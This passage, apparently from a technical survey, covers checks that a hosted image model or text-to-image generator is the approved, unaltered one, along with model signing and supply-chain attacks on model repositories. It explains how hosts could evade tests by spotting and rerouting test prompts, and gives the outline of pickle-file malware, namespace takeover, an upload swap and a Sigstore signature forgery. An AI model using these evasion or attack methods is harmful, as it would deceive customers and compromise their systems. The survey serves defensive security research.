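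Another possible cause is batch normalisation, which the Vanderbilt networks use. It rescales the numbers inside a network using running averages from its training images. If trigger images made up a large share of the training data, fine-tuning on clean images alone would shift these averages and could disturb the networks' response to the triggers. Adi and colleagues added only two triggers to each batch of 100 images, so their networks' averages would hardly have changed.

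Fine-tuning the same marked network at a tenth and a hundredth of the learning rate would test the first explanation. If the mark survives, the scheme detects retraining only at high learning rates, and an attacker can avoid detection by using a low one. So far, a broken mark is a good sign that someone has altered the network, but an intact mark is only weak evidence that nobody has.

### Attackers who know the trigger

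Robinette and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows how the check works can get past it. The attacker alters the network, then trains it, as the maker did, to return the green image for photographs with the purple patch. This takes little compute, since the team ran all its experiments on a single Mac.

The test with nine fake triggers shows that a guess close to the real trigger fails. But a host doesn't have to guess, because every check sends it the trigger. A network that copies or denoises photographs should return something close to its input, so the host can compare the two for each request. A photograph that comes back solid green will stand out at the first check.

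Adi and colleagues discuss the same weakness. Once an owner has shown the triggers, an adversary can retrain the model on them. This does little harm in an ownership dispute, because the owner shows the triggers to a trusted judge. But integrity checks have to be repeated, and the party under suspicion sees every one.

One remedy they suggest is planting many triggers and revealing a different one at each check. For an image network, the maker could plant a few hundred noise images, each with a randomly chosen colour as its response. The colours have to be random because if every noise image produced green, the network would probably learn to output green for any noise, and the host would know the rule after one check. With unrelated pairs, a host that has seen ten triggers can retrain the network on those ten but knows nothing about the others.

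The customer also needs to know that the maker didn't invent a trigger after releasing the model. Adi and colleagues use cryptographic commitments for this. The maker publishes a commitment to each trigger and response at release, and reveals the contents of one at each check. The contents stay secret until then, when anyone can confirm that they match the commitment.

The supply of triggers is limited. A customer who used five new triggers every week would need 260 a year. Adi and colleagues' classifiers learned 100 with almost no loss of accuracy, but Quan and colleagues warn that image processing networks generally have less spare capacity. Robinette and colleagues tested only one mark per network. Adi and colleagues also outline a cryptographic proof that would allow unlimited checks without revealing any triggers, but they did not find an efficient version and left it as an open problem.

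Single-use triggers stop an attacker from retraining responses one by one, but they don't help if the alteration is slight enough to preserve all the responses. Noise images are also easy to recognise, so a host could send them to an intact copy of the model, as it could with the test queries for classifiers.

If fine-tuning breaks the mark, the maker has to plant it again after every authorised update, and should use new triggers each time. If it reused the old ones, a host still running last year's version would pass this year's check. Customers should also discard their old triggers, because the results of Adi and colleagues suggest that a network can keep an old planted response after a new one is planted. For a medical product, the maker would have to plant the mark before the final safety tests, since planting it afterwards would change the network that had passed them.

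### Comparing stored outputs instead

The Vanderbilt paper doesn't consider a simpler test. The maker picks an ordinary photograph, keeps it secret, runs it through the approved network and stores the output. Later, the customer sends the photograph to the host and compares the result with the stored one, pixel by pixel. Nobody has to plant anything, so image quality doesn't suffer. The host sees a normal request, and the maker can produce as many new tests as it likes.

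In ideal conditions this test is extremely sensitive. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, which a service normally rounds to whole brightness levels from 0 to 255. Suppose an alteration to the network shifts every value by 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.00255 of a brightness level. If the values are spread evenly between levels, the shift pushes 0.255% of them past a rounding point, so about 125 values change, and one would be enough to reveal the alteration.

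The Vanderbilt attacks must have caused much larger shifts than the one in the example. The marked UNet copied ImageNet photographs with an MSE of 0.0005. If fine-tuning changed its outputs by an MSE of only a tenth of that, the typical shift would be 0.007, about 700 times as large as in the example. Comparing the model's outputs with stored ones would very probably have caught all 63 attacks without any trigger. It would probably also catch the backdoor of Jiang and colleagues if someone planted it in an approved denoiser, because the backdoor training changes ordinary outputs slightly even when their quality stays the same.

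Most of these networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so one detailed photograph exercises nearly all of the filters. Some weights may still have no effect on the output for a given photograph, which is a reason to use several. No number of ordinary photographs would expose a backdoor that changes the output only for inputs with the attacker's secret signature.

In practice, the outputs of an unaltered network vary too. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Different chips add in different orders. Some also work in a 16-bit format that, between 0.5 and 1, can only represent values about 0.0005 apart, about fifty times the shift in the example.

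Compression is a bigger problem. The maker can store the compressed output if the service always compresses pictures the same way, but if the service changes its settings or software, the new picture may differ from the stored one everywhere. At a PSNR of 35 dB, the typical difference is 4.5 brightness levels, nearly 1,800 times the shift in the example.

The tester can run the approved network on every permitted chip and compression setting and set the threshold just above the largest difference, but any alteration with a smaller effect will then pass. *Fingerprinting Deep Image Restoration Models* (Quan, Teng and colleagues, 2023) uses a related test to establish ownership. The test compares the colours and local gradients in two models' outputs for a specially chosen image, and is designed to tolerate modest changes to the model. That tolerance would help with compression but would also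 hide some tampering.

A planted mark could do better under these conditions. Ordinary compression does not turn a green image into a photograph of a dog, so the customer can read the result even from a poor copy. The trigger can also survive compression and reduced colour depth. When Jiang and colleagues used their backdoor in DPIR to hide a secret picture, the recovered picture had an SSIM of 0.989 with the original. The SSIM was still 0.942 after they compressed the images to 40% quality, and 0.981 after they cut the colour depth from eight bits to four.

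This advantage depends on the mark turning a small change in the weights into a large change in the picture. If it takes 1,250 rounds of retraining to break the mark, the ordinary outputs will have changed visibly by then, and the customer doesn't need the mark. A useful experiment would make small edits to one network, such as flipping a few bits or pruning it lightly, and compare how often each test detects them when the outputs are compressed the same way.

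The case for a planted response is clearer with image generators. Many of them start from fresh random noise for every request, so even an unaltered model gives a different picture each time, and the maker has no single correct output to store. A trigger that always produced the same picture would provide one, but it would reveal changes to the model only if they also changed that picture.

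## Checking which text-to-image model a service runs

Third-party platforms resell access to several text-to-image models, and they can save money by secretly serving a cheaper one. *One Prompt to Verify Your Models* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of an image from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 at about $0.02, whereas anyone can download and run an open model such as Stable Diffusion 3 for free. A platform that advertised DALL-E 3 but ran Stable Diffusion would save about $20,000 a day on a million daily requests, minus the cost of running the open model.

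### Why a stored picture is no help

Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes a 512 by 512 pixel image from noise consisting of 16,384 random numbers, and different noise gives a different picture. Software normally generates these numbers from a seed, a single integer. Two copies of a model with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed give nearly the same picture on similar hardware. *PromptLA* points out that a tester who controls the seed can therefore compare images directly.

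Many services choose the seed themselves and don't reveal it. If the seed is a 32-bit number, an unaltered model can produce about 4.3 billion possible images from one prompt. Someone with a copy of the model would need about 270 years to generate them all at two seconds each. Even if the service accepts a seed, its software may turn that seed into different noise than the checker's software does. Some sampling methods also add fresh noise at every denoising step.

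A test therefore has to rely on something that doesn't depend on the seed, such as the subject of the picture or a statistic calculated from many pictures.

### A prompt that misfires on one model

VerifyPrompt, a method by Guo and colleagues, uses a prompt that produces the wrong image only on the claimed model. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates a bulldozer from "A photo of a cat 3T3t", while other models generate a cat. The model's owner creates the prompt and gives it to customers, who send it to the platform and check the result. Later papers refer to the method as TVN, its name before Guo and colleagues revised it.

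To find the ending, the owner compares text encodings, the lists of numbers into which a model's text encoder turns a prompt. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction, with 1 for exactly the same direction. For an encoder E, an original prompt p and an added ending δ, the quantity is

cos(E(p + δ), E(p))

TVN searches for five characters that minimize this for the claimed model and maximize it for several substitute models. It also tries to keep the similarity high in CLIP, a network that encodes both text and images. Many generators use CLIP's text encoder or one derived from it, so this should help the prompt work against models the owner didn't include in the search.

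The original version used a genetic algorithm. It started with 50 random endings and combined and changed them over 100 generations, keeping those that best balanced these aims. The owner then tried 1,000 of the resulting candidates on the claimed model and kept the one whose pictures matched the original prompt least. The revised version uses reinforcement learning, which uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next endings to try, and limits the search to 300 queries. In tests of endings up to eight characters long, accuracy rose with length up to five characters and then levelled off.

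To set the threshold, the owner generates ten pictures with the finished prompt and uses CLIP to score how well each one matches the prompt without its ending. A service passes if its own score is within three standard deviations of the mean of these scores. For the prompt made for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the mean was 19.3 and the standard deviation was 0.8, so the passing range was 16.9 to 21.7. Mismatched models scored above 27.

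The table gives the accuracy of the original version when the substitute models included all the models it might meet.

| Claimed model | One picture | Average of five pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 87% | 96% |
| Hunyuan-DiT 1.2 | 97% | 100% |
| Openjourney | 83% | 92% |

The average against eight models outside the search was 90.6% with one picture and 95.4% with five. Guo and colleagues also report over 90% for the revised version.

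Most of the errors for Stable Diffusion 2.1 would have favoured a dishonest platform. The published precision and recall are consistent with a test that passed every genuine picture and 26% of those from other models. So many false passes would be surprising given the wide gap between the scores, so single pictures probably vary more than the reported standard deviations suggest. With five pictures, the share of pictures from other models that passed falls to about 5%.

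Related models are harder to tell apart. Openjourney is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of 1.4. When a prompt made for one of Openjourney and Stable Diffusion 1.4 was run on the other, the score fell to 24.2, lower than for any other mismatched prompt and model. The search compares text encodings, so it has few differences to use when two models have nearly the same text encoder.

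### What the platform tests found

Guo and colleagues used the revised method to check Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Hunyuan-DiT 1.2 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing and running models. Both matched the official versions in all ten trials. Apart from one weak match, none of the other models they tried on the site resembled either of them. They also compared DALL-E 3 on a reselling service, One-API, with OpenAI's own service. The One-API version was the closest match in nine of ten trials and among the three closest in all ten.

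The three checks therefore found no substitution. They provide little evidence about how common cheating is, and a platform that passes can change its model later.

A platform can also recognise the test, because a string of random characters stands out. Guo and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. A simple perplexity filter caught all ten verification prompts in a set of 20 and wrongly flagged one ordinary prompt. A platform with such a filter could pay $0.02 for a real DALL-E 3 picture whenever a prompt looked suspicious, just as the host of a classifier can route test queries to an intact copy. According to *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026), attempts to conceal such tests make them less sensitive to tampering or harder to generate.

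### A prompt that misfires half the time

Other researchers have had less success with TVN. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* reports that TVN mistook Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 1.4. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, measured an average accuracy of only 0.60 for TVN. Their method, BPO, uses a prompt for which the claimed model sometimes generates one subject and sometimes another, while other models give consistent results.

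They began by mixing the encodings of "a photo of a corgi dog" and "a photo of a bagel":

e = (1 − σ) e_corgi + σ e_bagel

Here σ is the share of bagel in the mixture, not a standard deviation. Each model generated ten pictures at every step as σ rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Every model drew only corgis at first and only bagels at the end, but the range of σ that produced some of each differed between models.

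| Model | Share of bagel at which the model wavers |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| Openjourney | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 0.60 to 0.75 |

At a share of 0.40, for example, Stable Diffusion 2.1 sometimes draws a bagel, while the other four still draw only corgis.

Customers can't send a mixture of encodings to a service that accepts only text. The owner, who has the weights, therefore has to find a written prompt near such a boundary. BPO does this in three stages:

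1. The owner adds eight tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to an ordinary prompt and changes them step by step to push its encoding away from the original. A vision-language model checks whether the pictures still show the original subject. The owner keeps the first prompt that fails this check and the one just before it.
2. The owner mixes the encodings of these two prompts and tests the midpoint. If its picture still shows the original subject, the boundary lies between the midpoint and the failing prompt. Otherwise it lies on the other side. Ten such halvings narrow the gap to less than 0.001 of its original width.
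3. The owner adjusts the eight tokens again until the encoding of the written prompt is as close as possible to the point found by halving.

The halving is inexact because, near the boundary, the same encoding produces different subjects with different seeds. A single image can therefore send the search into the wrong half.

The owner runs the procedure on ten ordinary prompts and keeps the result whose pictures vary most. A customer then requests ten pictures, and a vision-language model counts how many fail to show the original subject. If r is the share that fail, the consistency score is

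C = |2r − 1|

When half the pictures fail, r is 0.5 and C is 0, the least consistent result possible. When nine out of ten fail, r is 0.9 and C is 0.8. C is 1 if the model always draws the original subject or never does. The service passes if its C is no higher than the value the owner measured.

This rule can easily reject an honest service. Suppose the genuine model fails half the time in the long run and the owner's ten pictures split five to five, giving a C of 0. An honest service then passes only if its own ten pictures also split evenly, which happens 25% of the time. If the owner's pictures had split six to four, it would pass 66% of the time.

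In the published results, however, the genuine model always passed. The researchers may have used the same pictures to set the limit and to test the model, which would guarantee a pass. An owner could make the rule more reliable by generating many batches and choosing a limit that the genuine model meets in, say, 99% of them.

### How many decisions lie behind the accuracy figures

Zhao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.96 for BPO and 0.60 for TVN on the same five claimed models. BPO scored 1.00 on four of them and 0.80 on the fifth, Stable Diffusion 2.1. TVN scored 0.50, 1.00, 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17.

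All of BPO's scores are multiples of one-fifth, and all of TVN's are multiples of one-sixth. The precision figures fit the same pattern, so the researchers apparently tested BPO's prompt for each claimed model on that model and four others, but tested the earlier methods on that model and five others. If so, BPO made 24 correct decisions out of 25, and TVN made 18 out of 30.

The extra candidate doesn't explain BPO's lead. Without it, TVN would have between 14 and 17 correct decisions out of 25, depending on which of its answers were dropped. But the test is very small, and most of its candidates are wrong models. A rule that rejected every service would score 0.80 on five candidates and 0.83 on six, although it would be useless to an honest platform.

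BPO's average covers 25 decisions, so one decision changes it by 0.04. The vision-language model Zhao and colleagues chose differs by only that much from the two alternatives they tried, which both averaged 0.92. The later stages of the method also add only a few correct decisions. The failing prompt from the first stage already scored 0.84, or 21 out of 25, and it scored higher than the finished prompt on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The paper reports an average of 0.80 for the prompt just before the failing one, but the five scores it lists average 0.68.

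BPO's advantage in computing time is clearer. It doesn't need to load substitute models, and it took an average of 159 seconds to make a prompt on one graphics card, compared with 321 seconds for TVN.

### Fingerprints that survive modification

Some prompts have the opposite effect and give almost the same picture with every seed. This is called collapsed generation, and it can happen when a model has memorised a training image. One such prompt for Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a product title for a pencil pleat curtain. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* describes how owners can use these prompts to recognise copies of their models.

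An owner can find candidate prompts by recording the model's error on each training image, since memorised images tend to have unusually low errors. The owner then generates four pictures for each candidate and keeps the prompts whose pictures are most alike. A check requests four pictures for each of four of these prompts, for a total of 16 requests. A suspect model matches if its pictures are so similar that ordinary prompts would give such a result less than once in 10,000 times.

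The researchers trained four small diffusion models on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. Each model's fingerprints matched that model and none of the others. The fingerprints of Stable Diffusion 1.4 still matched after the researchers removed 30% of the model's weights or stored the weights in 4-bit form, and also matched three fine-tuned versions of the model.

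These prompts are also harder to spot than TVN's. Their average perplexity was 42 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 51 for 2.1, compared with 295 and 244 for TVN's. The researchers tested written prompts only on these two older models. Memorised pictures are rarer in newer models because their developers remove more duplicate training images.

TrajPrint, the method in *Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting*, uses the starting noise in place of a prompt. The owner hides a 48-bit message in a picture, runs a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards to find the noise that leads to that picture, and adjusts the noise until the model reproduces the message reliably. In tests on five models, the right model recovered at least 97.8% of the bits and the wrong ones 53% to 59%, against 50% for guessing. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the Stable Diffusion models still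 recovered 92% to 96%. The method only works if the service accepts noise supplied by the customer, which many commercial services don't.

The paper also tested a simpler fingerprint, made by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the message appeared. It failed on every model that the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA or with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. An integrity check using this fingerprint would reject fine-tuned copies but accept entirely different models, on which it recovered 66% to 77% of the bits, enough to count as a match. Oddly, the fine-tuned copies did worse than unrelated models, and the paper gives no bit scores for the copies that might explain why.

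### Recognising a model is not showing that it is unaltered

The collapsed-generation test matches Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the fingerprints of 1.4 with near certainty. This suits an owner who wants to recognise derived models, but a customer who pays for version 1.5 and receives 1.4 needs a test that distinguishes the two. *PromptLA* counts this replacement as an integrity violation.

The same measurement could sometimes serve both to find stolen copies and to test integrity, with different thresholds. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TrajPrint's bit accuracy was 99.8% before modification and 93.8% to 95.5% after LoRA fine-tuning. For a set of 20 fingerprints with 48 bits each, this is an increase from about 2 wrong bits to between 43 and 60. An owner looking for stolen copies can ignore this increase, but an integrity tester could treat more than ten errors as a sign of alteration. Even this stricter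 test would miss some changes, such as reducing the weights to 16 bits, which left the accuracy at 99.7% or 99.8%.

Guo and colleagues mainly tested VerifyPrompt on separate models, but they also tried it on fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They trained each copy on batches of 32 pictures from DiffusionDB, a collection of generated images and their prompts.

| Training steps | Copies recognised as different |
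|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 3,000 | 72.6% |
| 5,000 | 86.3% |
| 7,000 | 88.3% |
| 9,000 | 85.3% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% |

The test raised no false alarms on the unaltered model (0 steps). After 3,000 steps, when the model had processed 96,000 pictures, the test still missed 27% of the altered copies. People often train a LoRA on a few dozen pictures, and Guo and colleagues report no test of such a small change. Their prompt search may also limit sensitivity, because it targets the text encoder and fine-tuning often changes only the denoising network.

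A BPO prompt might be more sensitive, since a small change in the weights could move the boundary it sits on. But ten pictures are too few to measure a small shift. If an alteration raised r from 0.5 to 0.6, a tester would need about 260 pictures to detect it nine times out of ten with a 5% false alarm rate. At $0.02 each, they would cost about $5.

### Tests for an altered generator

A fragile test for a diffusion model needs a reference for how the approved version's images vary. The reference should cover the settings as well as the weights, since a host can save money by running fewer denoising steps. The tester also needs to know how often an unaltered service would fail the test. At least two tests for image generators use this approach without embedding a mark in the model.

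*PromptLA* describes the first integrity test for text-to-image diffusion models. The tester sends the same prompt many times to the approved model and the suspect one, then uses Inception-v3, an image classifier, to convert each image into numerical features. The tester summarises each model's features with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D, to measure how far apart the two distributions are. For a single feature, if both distributions have standard deviation s and their means differ by d, then D = d²/(2s²). For example, if the standard deviation is 2 and the mean moves from 10 to 11, D is 0.125.

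Two batches from the same model also differ by chance, so the score allows for this:

β = D(P‖Q) / D(P‖P′) − 1

P and P′ come from two batches of images generated by the approved model, and Q comes from a batch generated by the suspect model. If the divergence is 0.05 between the two approved batches and 0.125 between an approved batch and the suspect batch, β is 1.5. An unaltered model should score around 0.

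Some prompts reveal a change much better than others. The search takes five prompts at a time from a library written by GPT-4, generates images from them in rounds, and drops those that are clearly less revealing. It reports an alteration if the best prompt's score reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise moves on to the next five. The prompts are ordinary, so the host has little reason to treat them as tests.

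The experiments covered four generators, including Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1. The alterations were full fine-tuning, LoRA, random noise added to the weights and replacement by an older version. The mean AUC, which is the probability that an altered model scores higher than an unaltered one, was above 0.96, compared with 0.5 for chance. The detection rate depends on the threshold the tester chooses and how many false alarms they accept. The test can also miss a change that affects only prompts outside the library. For example, if someone has taught the model a new subject under a made-up word, the clearest evidence appears when the prompt contains that word, which the tester doesn't know.

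*FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) checks single pictures and needs no special prompts. An auditor collects 100,000 pictures while the provider is known to be running the approved generator, then trains a network to recognise the faint, noise-like traces that the generator leaves. The network's first layer predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the error, which removes most of the scene. Later layers score small patches of the picture, and the most suspicious patches determine the result.

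The training program creates examples of unacceptable images by blurring, compressing or otherwise altering approved ones, so the auditor doesn't need pictures from any other generator. The auditor then uses another 10,000 approved pictures to set the threshold so that about 1% of genuine pictures fail. A customer who checks 1,000 pictures from an honest service should therefore expect about ten false alarms. When the false-alarm limit was 0.1%, detecting substitutions from single pictures was less reliable, but checking a small batch together largely restored the performance.

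Yao and Juarez tested whether FARE detects when a host replaces a model with a similar version, or with a variant that needs fewer computing resources because of quantisation, pruning or fewer denoising steps. FARE consistently detected more of these substitutions than earlier methods that also learned only from the approved model's pictures. Any picture can serve as a test, so a host can't pass by recognising special queries and sending only those to the approved model. The host could still try to alter a substitute's pictures until they pass. FARE remained effective against two attacks of this kind, but Yao and Juarez didn't test attacks developed on an imitation of the auditor's network.

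The traces come from the parts of the generator that produce the image, so an attacker who replaced only the text encoder might leave the traces intact. A picture of the wrong subject could then pass the check, and the auditor would have to compare pictures with their prompts to notice the mismatch.

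## Signed model files and attacks on model repositories

Anyone who downloads a model can check its files directly, which is far more sensitive than testing the images a service returns. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, explains that a stored hash shows whether the files have changed since the user recorded the hash, but not whether they were the right files to begin with. A digital signature also shows who vouches for them.

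In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues explain in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. Nothing on public model-sharing sites shows that an uploaded model matches the one that came out of training. In June, OpenSSF published its signature format as a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

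### Signing and checking a model

The maker signs files with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the linked public key. A model usually consists of several files, and signing each one separately isn't enough. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then combine signed files that don't belong together. For example, someone could pair this year's denoising network with last year's text encoder, and both signatures would be valid.

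OMS uses one signature for the whole collection. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which the tool produces in four steps:

1. It calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder, including settings as well as weights.
2. It lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the maker's private key.
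4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate small file, and leaves the model's own files alone.

A model's maker can sign it with a long-lived key, but anyone who steals that key can sign other files in the maker's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids this by using a new key for each signing. The maker logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the new key to that account. The signing tool then signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.

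According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it, but the insider's signature would pass the check until someone noticed the log entry. The instructions in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) therefore tell makers to watch the log for signatures they don't recognise.

To check a model, the user gives the tool the folder, the signature file and the identity of the expected signer. The tool checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises users to run this check right after downloading a model and again just before loading it into memory.

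### One altered weight

Suppose a denoiser comes in a folder with three files, and an intruder changes one weight from 0.5 to 0.50000006, the next number the 32-bit format can store. This flips a single bit. The denoised pictures would look the same, and most would probably be identical once rounded to whole brightness levels, but the file's hash would be completely different. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

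| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the file on disk | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 41c7… | 41c7… | Yes |
| denoiser.safetensors | 9e02… | b85d… | No |
| README.md | 6fa3… | 6fa3… | Yes |

The intruder could replace 9e02… with b85d… in the manifest. All three files would then match the manifest, but the maker's signature would not, because the maker signed the original version.

The intruder could also sign the altered model with their own key. The files would match the manifest and the signature would be valid, but the signer would be wrong. The check detects this only if the user specifies whose signature to expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to accept only signatures tied to one particular IBM email address.

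The user also has to know which version to expect, because the maker's signature on last year's release is still valid. The manifest covers only the files in the folder, so the check can't detect a LoRA file that the user's software loads from elsewhere.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. Signed models carry a "Signed" badge in the catalogue. The badge does not verify the copy on a user's disk, so to check that copy, users have to download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate and run the tool. NVIDIA demonstrates this with DashCamNet, a network that detects objects in dashcam video.

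Google has tried a more automatic approach on Kaggle, its site for sharing data and models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experimental prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and later checks the signature and displays the result. Because this is an experiment, it isn't evidence that models on Kaggle are generally signed. IBM also calls its signing experimental, and the signing tool was still listed as alpha software on its package page in October 2025.

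To check IBM's signatures, users must download the large weight files separately, make sure the folder contains no extra files, tell the tool to ignore two items left by the download software, and enter IBM's signing address and the address of its login service. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing*, warn that hard-to-use tools can lead people to skip the check.

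CoSAI's guidance sets out three levels of adoption. At the first, the maker signs the finished model. At the second, signatures also link each model to the ones it came from. At the third, the maker adds signed statements about things like training data and test scores, and the user's software accepts or rejects a model according to a written policy.

The second level would suit image generators, which people often fine-tune or compress and then share again. Someone who quantised a generator would check the original's signature, sign the smaller version and record the link between them. Users could then see who made the smaller version and which model it came from. They would still have to trust that person's claim that quantisation was the only change.

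CoSAI also advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends. If they wait until publication, an insider could alter the model before then, and the developers would sign the altered version.

### Taking over an abandoned name

The CoSAI guidance argues that signing completely removes the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model. This is true only if users check that the right party signed the model.

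Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, identifies each model by an account name and a model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) reports that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register the same name and upload a different model under the old address. Software that requests the original model by name then downloads the new one.

They illustrate this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. Another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so clinics that use the model have no reason to update their software. DentalAI's staff then delete the old account, and an attacker registers it and uploads a malicious model with the same name. The redirect stops working, and the clinics' software starts to download the attacker's model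 without any interruption. If DentalAI had deleted its account without moving the model, requests would have failed for a while, which might have warned someone.

Saraf and Balassiano tried the takeover on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. For each, they registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing hidden code. When they deployed the model, the code gave them remote access to the environment where it ran. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names an attacker could take over. They report no real attacks of this kind. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment.

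A signature check would have stopped the takeover if the original maker had signed the model and the user required that maker's signature. A user who accepted any valid signature, or looked up the expected signer on the current model page, would have accepted the attacker's model.

Signing by the hub, as in the Kaggle prototype, could also mislead users if the hub identified signers by account name and let new users take old names. An attacker who took an old name could then produce a signature carrying exactly the name the user expected. To prevent this, signatures would have to refer to something that nobody can re-register, such as a permanent account number. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports a related weakness in the package site npm, which tied publishing rights to a code repository's name instead of its permanent ID.

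Saraf and Balassiano recommend a simpler defence that works without signatures. The user's software can request a specific version of the model by its commit identifier, a long code calculated from the repository's contents. The attacker's new repository wouldn't contain that version, so the download would fail. Organisations can also check a model and then keep their own copy.

### Malicious files that a scanner missed

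ReversingLabs, a security company, found malicious code in two Hugging Face models that the site's scanner had not flagged. The company named the technique nullifAI. The files used pickle, a common format for storing Python data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the data. These instructions can include commands to run other programs, so opening the file is enough to start an attack.

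Both files began with malicious instructions that opened a connection giving the attacker control of the computer, and the rest of each file was broken. Python runs the instructions in order, so the attack ran before Python reached the error. The scanner, Picklescan, checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous instructions. The attacker had also compressed the files in an unusual format, which ReversingLabs thinks is probably why Picklescan missed them.

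To test the effect of the broken data, ReversingLabs made a pickle file that wrote some text to disk, and Picklescan flagged it. When the researchers inserted one faulty byte just before the end, Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous instructions, although opening the file still wrote the text. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the report and improved the scanner.

A signature would not have revealed anything wrong with these files, because nobody had altered them since their author uploaded them and they didn't imitate a well-known model. The author could have signed them, and they would have passed any integrity check. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of the method. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's page about the incident, *nullifAI*, nonetheless lists its cause under "Trust and Signing".

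A user who loaded only models signed by a short list of trusted makers would have been safe. CoSAI mentions another possible rule, a ban on pickle files. Makers can instead store weights in the safetensors format, which holds numbers and their descriptions but no instructions to run. Users who accept pickle files have to check the signature before opening them, because afterwards the attacker might already control the computer that runs the check.

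### A model swapped during upload

An attacker can also intercept a model while a company uploads it to a cloud service. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI. Unless the customer chose a storage location, the software used one with a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. An attacker who knew the customer's project ID, which is often public, could create that location first and receive the upload.

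Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote a program that automatically replaced the uploaded model. In a test, the program detected the file after 0.8 seconds and had replaced it by 1.4 seconds, before Google's service read it at 2.5 seconds. When the researchers deployed the model, their code ran inside Google's systems and collected login credentials, which they could use to read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project. Google fixed the flaw in April 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no sign of real attacks.

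A signature could have exposed the swap, but only if the customer had signed the model before uploading it and Google's service had checked for the customer's signature immediately before loading. A check by the customer before the upload would have passed, because the right file left the customer's computer. If the service had instead signed the file it read at 2.5 seconds, it would have signed the attacker's model in the customer's name.

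### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that a particular signer approved the files, not that the model is sound. Like a matching hash, it doesn't rule out a backdoor that was added before the files were signed. CoSAI says that a signature also doesn't establish a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells model makers to test for these separately.

An attacker who gets into the maker's release process can obtain genuine signatures too. This happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, which publishes popular software for detecting objects in images. According to Nesbitt, the project's own automated process produced the first malicious releases, with valid signed records of their origin. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked access token, and those releases had no such records. The difference helped investigators work out what had happened, but it didn't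 protect anyone who installed the first batch.

Signing software can also have faults. In Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, the security company describes a flaw that let an attacker with one stolen login token forge Sigstore signatures indefinitely. Sigstore accepts keys of a type called Ed25519, for which a signature consists of a number s and a point R on a mathematical curve. The signature is valid if

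sB = R + hA

where B is a fixed point, A is the signer's public key and h is a number calculated partly from the message. Sigstore accepted a public key that behaves like zero. The term hA then disappears, so the equation no longer depends on the message, and one signature is valid for every possible file.

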